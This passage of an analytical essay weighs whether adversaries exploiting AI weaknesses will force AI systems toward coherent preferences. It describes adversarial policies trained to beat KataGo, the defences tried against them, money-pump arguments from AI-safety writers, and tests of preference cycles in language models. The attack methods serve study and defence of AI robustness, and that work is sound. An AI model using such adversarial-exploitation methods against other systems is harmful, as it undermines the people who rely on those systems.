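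As the table suggests, the adversary needed a lot of information. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position to see how KataGo would respond, though it had no direct access to the network's internal numbers. Less information can be enough to win, however. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and learned to beat top programs without a computer's help.

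None of this suggests that KataGo has cyclic preferences. It chooses moves partly by estimating its chance of winning, a single number for each position. In the games it lost, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the decisive capture, often just one move earlier. KataGo misjudged who was winning, much as the player using fictitious play mispredicts her opponent's next move.

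Wang and colleagues showed that a very strong Go program can still lose to a weak one built to beat it, although many researchers had reasons to expect such cycles to disappear among strong players. In idealised versions of self-play, a program provably converges to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which may well be true of players who are all trying to play good Go.

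Go also differs from rock-paper-scissors in having a best strategy that uses no randomness, because players take turns and can see the whole board, and the rules keep games from going on forever. A perfect Go player could publish its reply to every position and opponents still couldn't exploit it. A complete repair of KataGo would therefore have to make it judge positions correctly, but wouldn't have to make its moves unpredictable.

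### Where the defences stand

To repair the weakness, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to include positions from the attack in a small share of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching more deeply.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows the results when the defended programs searched 65,536 times per move.

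| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an adversary, then a defender, in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds if it could search a little, and adversaries generally beat the earlier defenders, so the two sides did not return to strategies that had already failed. But the experiment ended without producing a safe strategy. Another adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of its games against the final defender at a lower search setting, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. It won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much.

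Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against many more kinds of attack might eventually work, since defending against any one fixed adversary took few resources. They also suggest training methods that look for unexploitable strategies, and programs that keep learning while someone is trying to exploit them. All of these would improve how a program plays without changing its goal of winning.

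In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* so that a program could better account for patterns that stretch across the board. This reduced the original adversary's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The figures come from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, so they don't show how the new design would perform against an adversary trained against it.

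In 2026, KataGo was still stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2 to 1 in a three-game match in July. But *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start in his first win, which was also the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game.

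A month later Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing in a strange and apparently stupid way. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke added that this works even if the human gives the program a nine-stone head start. This is one champion's account, not a controlled test of the latest defences, but it matches what the Go expert on Wang's team had already done against a top-ranked program online.

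## Arguments that adversaries will make AI systems coherent

KataGo's attackers exploited its judgement, not its preferences. A well-known argument in AI safety predicts that adversaries will go after cyclic preferences too, and that capable AI systems will end up without any. It runs like this:

1. An adversary can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, making it lose resources and get nothing in return.
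2. Capable adversaries will find such agents and exploit them.
3. Developers will repair or replace the systems that lose, or the systems will repair themselves.
4. Competition will therefore leave only systems with transitive preferences.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. Other agents have an incentive to look for such irrationalities and exploit them for money, and Omohundro thinks that competing species put similar pressure on one another. Markets and evolution act only on the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, but an AI that can redesign itself could remove every weakness it can foresee, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. *Rational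 agents have universal drives* (2013) likewise describes any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the idea from cycles to inconsistent rates of exchange. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so however much she likes oranges, she would have done better not to trade. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a powerful AI still goes in circles somewhere, he suggests, people may be unable to notice, so it may make sense for them to treat the AI as coherent. This doesn't settle what happens between AI systems, since another AI might notice the circle and exploit it.

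Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways coherence arguments could affect real systems. A system may have reason to reform its own preferences, its makers may have reason to build or select more coherent systems, and coherent systems may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones. Grace focuses on self-reform and expects the other two to work similarly, but says she hasn't thought them through.

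### How much coherence a money pump can enforce

Many versions of the argument rely on "coherence theorems" to conclude that AI systems will satisfy all the axioms of expected-utility theory. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects their axioms with maximising expected utility, but it isn't about losing money or passing up better options. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, does concern agents that pass up something better, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive.

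Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, it would choose the egg once a dollar was added to it. If the agent still has no preference with the extra dollar, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

An exploiter could try to profit from this gap. The agent has the egg and a dollar, swaps both for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It has no preference against either swap, but it ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent gave up the egg and the dollar, so it must then refuse the egg alone. It loses nothing by refusing, because it didn't prefer the egg alone to the album.

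The rule would, however, require the professor with cyclic preferences to act against them. After she pays $1 to swap contract A for C, the dean offers her B for another dollar. She has turned down A, which she prefers to B, so the rule requires her to refuse, even though she would rather pay the dollar for B than keep C. Thornley's proof that the rule never requires agents to act against their preferences assumes that their strict preferences are transitive, so his defence of incomplete preferences doesn't extend to cyclic ones.

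In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a small theorem that does connect preferences with money pumps. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y, with a negative number if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose that no round trip has a positive total. Then

if A(x, y) > 0 and A(y, z) > 0, then A(z, x) < 0.

If an agent paid a net amount to trade from x to y to z and back to x, whoever arranged the trades would make money. The bettor on two-runner races avoids this loss, because her payments for any round trip among the six bets add up to zero.

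Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles of strict preference, while expected-utility theory needs the other axioms and a stronger form of transitivity that also covers indifference. An agent could therefore be safe from this kind of pump without being coherent.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds another gap, besides completeness, in continuity, the axiom that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C should accept some small enough risk of C for the chance of getting A instead of B. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, another to avoid a 1% risk, another to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on indefinitely. Each penny buys a smaller reduction in risk than the last, but because it always buys some reduction, the agent never faces a guaranteed loss. Bales is more optimistic than Thornley about completeness. He defines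 preferences by how a system would choose, and suspects that on this definition a money pump against incomplete preferences does work.

These objections weaken the prediction that adversaries will turn AI systems into expected-utility maximisers. The narrower prediction that adversaries will eliminate cycles of strict preference depends more on the premises about adversaries and repair.

### When going in circles is what the agent wants

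Shah had earlier argued that knowing that a system is coherent does not help predict how it will behave. In Grace's account of the argument, a creature lies on the ground and twitches. It maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to anything else. A similar function can be constructed for any behaviour, including paying three fees to get back to the same contract, since the professor might enjoy that series of swaps.

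Grace replies that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not only on its behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably drive off eventually.

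She also describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so it now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it paid extra for. If the assistant wants a good membership and low costs, both it and its user have a reason to change how it chooses. The assistant would have no such reason if it loved this exact sequence of purchases.

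This seems right, though limited. It preserves the claim that incoherent systems face pressure to change, but makes that claim harder to test, because an observer must find out what the system wants as well as what it does. Shah's comments on Thornley's post are compatible with Grace's view. Shah writes that arguments about AI risk also need to explain why a system would have goals at all, and that some plausible explanations don't rely on coherence.

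### Finding a cycle worth exploiting

The argument works only if adversaries exploit cyclic preferences in practice. Bales points out that a system gains nothing from immunity to exploitation that would never happen. To run a money pump, an adversary must know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, only someone who can supply the mineral can exploit the cycle.

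Participants in the forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* had trouble finding a clear case of a person being money-pumped. The person who started the discussion had been looking for one for months. Several of the suggested cases don't meet the conditions for a money pump. One participant knew of a man who would buy a games console, realise that he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console cheaply and do much the same a few months later. He lost money each time, but his circumstances changed between buying the console, when he hadn't yet thought about the rent, and selling it, when the rent was due. Another suggestion was gamblers who keep returning to the casino, but they may be paying for the excitement.

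The thread also includes reasons why real pumps might be rare. Finding a cycle takes time and computing power, which may not be worth spending for the few trades the victim will make before noticing. Victims can drop a preference after losing something because of it. Successful exploiters eventually run out of victims because the victims go broke or learn. One contributor adds that a hostile AI could probably find people's cycles faster than they could correct them, but that an AI with such resources might have better ways to get what it wanted.

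Bales makes a similar point about exploitation in general. Employers can exploit people through economic power, fraudsters through false information, and skilled investors through knowing more about the market. None of these methods requires the victim to have cyclic preferences, so if an AI system's preferences became transitive, an adversary could switch to another method.

### Who repairs the preferences, and at what cost

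Suppose an adversary does find a cycle and makes money from it. The system still has to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for a system to reform itself:

- It can detect the problem in its preferences.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
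- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The third condition does not obviously hold, because an agent that approves of every swap in a cycle might conclude that the whole series was good, fees included. It would see a problem only if it cared how the end of the series compares with the beginning.

An AI with cyclic preferences may also have a reason to keep them. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C. It will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would consider a waste because it prefers C to A. The original AI might still accept this waste to prevent larger losses.

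Developers don't have that difficulty, because they needn't share the system's preferences. Bales expects them to work hard to make systems competent, helped by AI tools and by market competition, which eliminates weak systems. But he argues that effort spent making preferences consistent could instead go into teaching the system more about finance, which might protect it better. He also argues that full consistency across a detailed model of the world would take too much computation, so a system would have to settle for an approximation or a coarser model.

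Bales concludes that these costs probably outweigh the benefits of complete immunity. He finds it more plausible that pressure will push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace defends the argument, but she also leaves open how strong the pressure is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, though she warns that machines may be easier to reform.

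### Two mistaken inferences from cyclic games

Dominance cycles can seem to bear directly on this dispute, and there are two ways to go wrong in opposite directions.

Competitors often form cycles in which each beats the next and none drives out the rest. This doesn't show that incoherent preferences can survive competition, unless the cycle comes from a cycle in at least one competitor's preferences. The cycle in rock-paper-scissors doesn't come from cyclic preferences, and the cycles among lizards and bacteria don't depend on preferences at all.

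A small model shows that strategies can beat each other in a cycle when no agent has cyclic preferences, and that having such preferences can still be a disadvantage. Trading programs meet at random and play rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round. Some always play rock, some paper and some scissors, and all of them simply prefer more money to less. Suppose a few more programs always play paper but also have cyclic preferences among three data suppliers, and pay switching fees that average 3 cents a round. Against any opponent, they earn an average of 3 cents a round less than the ordinary paper programs, which therefore strictly dominate them.

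In the replicator model, a standard model of selection, each type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average earnings minus the average for the whole population. If f is the share of fee-paying paper programs and p the share of ordinary ones, the population average cancels out and

f/p after t rounds = (f/p at the start) × e^(−0.03t).

After 100 rounds, the ratio has fallen to about 5% of its original value. It keeps falling whether rock, paper or scissors is the most common, so the dominance cycle can continue while the programs with cyclic preferences disappear. But if no supplier charges for switching, the ratio doesn't change.

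The opposite mistake is to infer from losses in cyclic games that competition puts agents with incoherent preferences at a disadvantage. Players in these games can lose every round to an opponent who has studied them, but the inference assumes that they lose because their preferences are cyclic. KataGo and the player who imitates the winner lose for other reasons.

A cyclic game can cause an agent with coherent preferences to lose more than one with cyclic preferences. Suppose two players each face an expert for 100 rounds at $1 a round. One has coherent preferences but always plays rock, and loses $100. The other is the professor, who has cyclic preferences among contracts but plays each move at random with equal probability. Her random play breaks even on average, and her cyclic preferences lose her nothing because nobody in the tournament is selling contracts. If the organiser dropped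 the player who lost more, the player with cyclic preferences would remain.

Bales has a better argument that intransitivity can survive competition, and it doesn't depend on which strategies beat which. Many company boards in competitive markets decide by majority vote, so a board can act on cyclic preferences even when none of its members has them. Bales infers that either such cycles cause few problems in practice or voting has benefits that make up for those problems.

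The evidence is suggestive but indirect. Boards could form cycles, but that doesn't show how often they do, or that any company has survived repeated losses from one. Boards may also have rules against reopening decisions, which would limit the damage. His second example, of democracies whose preferences change with each government, is even weaker because the loop combines the preferences of different governments in different years. The country may still waste money reversing its policies, like Grace's company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities. But the waste comes from a change of decision-maker, so making each government's preferences transitive would not prevent it.

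### What dominance cycles change about the argument

When strategies dominate one another in a cycle, competition does not keep favoring the same one. Paper is the best choice while rock is common, but not once scissors becomes common. Systems that have survived one set of rivals may therefore do badly against the next. The preferences that competition favors can change in the same way, even when all of them are transitive.

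Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a case in which an agent benefits from changing its values. An agent that starts to value revenge, and lets others see this, may deter attacks. Suppose the victim of an attack loses 5, and loses another 2 if it takes revenge. Rivals who check first and fear revenge will attack only a forgiving agent, so it loses 5 and a vengeful one loses 0. If rivals attack regardless, the vengeful agent loses 7 and the forgiving one loses 5. Which preferences do better therefore depends on the rivals. Neither agent has cyclic preferences, and competition might favor first one and then the other without ever producing an agent that does.

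In a game where every move loses to another, an adversary can often find a predictable player's weakness by watching the player or by training against a copy. Exploiting cyclic preferences with a money pump usually takes more work, because the adversary has to discover at least three strict preferences and have the right trades to offer. Where both methods are available, competition may therefore put much more pressure on AI systems to avoid predictable play than to avoid cyclic preferences.

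Finally, a coherent agent can still be exploited. Omohundro says that an agent is vulnerable unless it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. This does not imply that maximisers are invulnerable, and Bales explicitly rejects that claim. Transitive preferences protect against trades that exploit a cycle, but a coherent agent with false beliefs can pay $60 for a worthless share that it expects to be worth $100, and can do so again the next day if the seller is convincing. The adversarial argument gives developers a reason to remove preference cycles, but they would be mistaken to assume that the resulting agent is secure against adversaries.

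### Selection that favours cyclic choices

The argument assumes that selection works against intransitive choice. The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer challenged this assumption in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), using a model in which a foraging animal has to avoid both starving and being eaten. The better of two options then depends on the animal's energy reserves and on what it can expect to find later. They showed that an animal making the best possible choices can violate transitivity.

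The model describes how an animal chooses between pairs of foraging options. It doesn't show that the animal would accept a loss to go round a cycle while its reserves and prospects stayed the same. Like the cat that wanted a balanced diet, the animal can have a single measure of success, its fitness, and still seem inconsistent to an observer who records only which option it took. So natural selection can produce cyclic choices without producing the cyclic preferences that a money pump requires. Changing the choices to remove the cycle could leave the animal worse off.

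Comparisons between species don't clearly support the argument either. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. This may be because more intelligent agents notice more differences between options, and so have more preferences to keep consistent. If so, greater capability could make cycles more likely, at least until something corrects them. Bales doesn't regard this as decisive, and animals and humans differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of intelligence.

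### Cycles in language models' own choices

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask the same model about thousands of pairs. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money, and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They fitted a utility to each outcome and checked how often preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle. Cycles were rarer in more capable models and fell below 1% in the largest ones, compared with 25% for coin flips.

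They measured which of two written descriptions a model chose when it had to pick one. This is closer to preference than the win rates and judges' verdicts discussed earlier, since the question is about what the model itself would prefer. But the models gave up nothing for the outcomes they picked, so the results don't show what the models would give up for them, or whether they would choose the same way when acting as agents.

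A forced choice also can't easily distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If a model always picks the option listed first, averaging the two orders gives 50%, so the model looks indifferent even though it may have no view. Thornley's test with the egg and the album would help. Researchers could add a small benefit to one outcome and see whether the model then chooses it reliably. A low rate of cycles supports the claim that strict preferences are acyclic, but even a rate of zero wouldn't refute Thornley's objection to completeness.

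The link with capability matches the comparison of 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*, but cycles still occur, as in GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the runaway car.

The trend fits the prediction that more capable systems will have fewer cyclic preferences, but it could have arisen without adversaries running money pumps on these models. Training that makes a model's answers more accurate and less dependent on wording could remove many cycles as a side effect. So could training that rewards good final results, since a strategy that spends resources to go in a circle will score badly. A test of the adversarial argument would have to compare systems that lost resources through their cycles during training with otherwise similar systems that did not.

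The remaining cycles may not be worth much to an exploiter. If 1% of sets of three options form a cycle, an adversary that picks sets at random and asks about every pair needs about 300 questions on average to find one. A program can easily ask that many. But cycles are more likely among options that a model likes almost equally, and a model that barely prefers one option to another would pay very little to switch.
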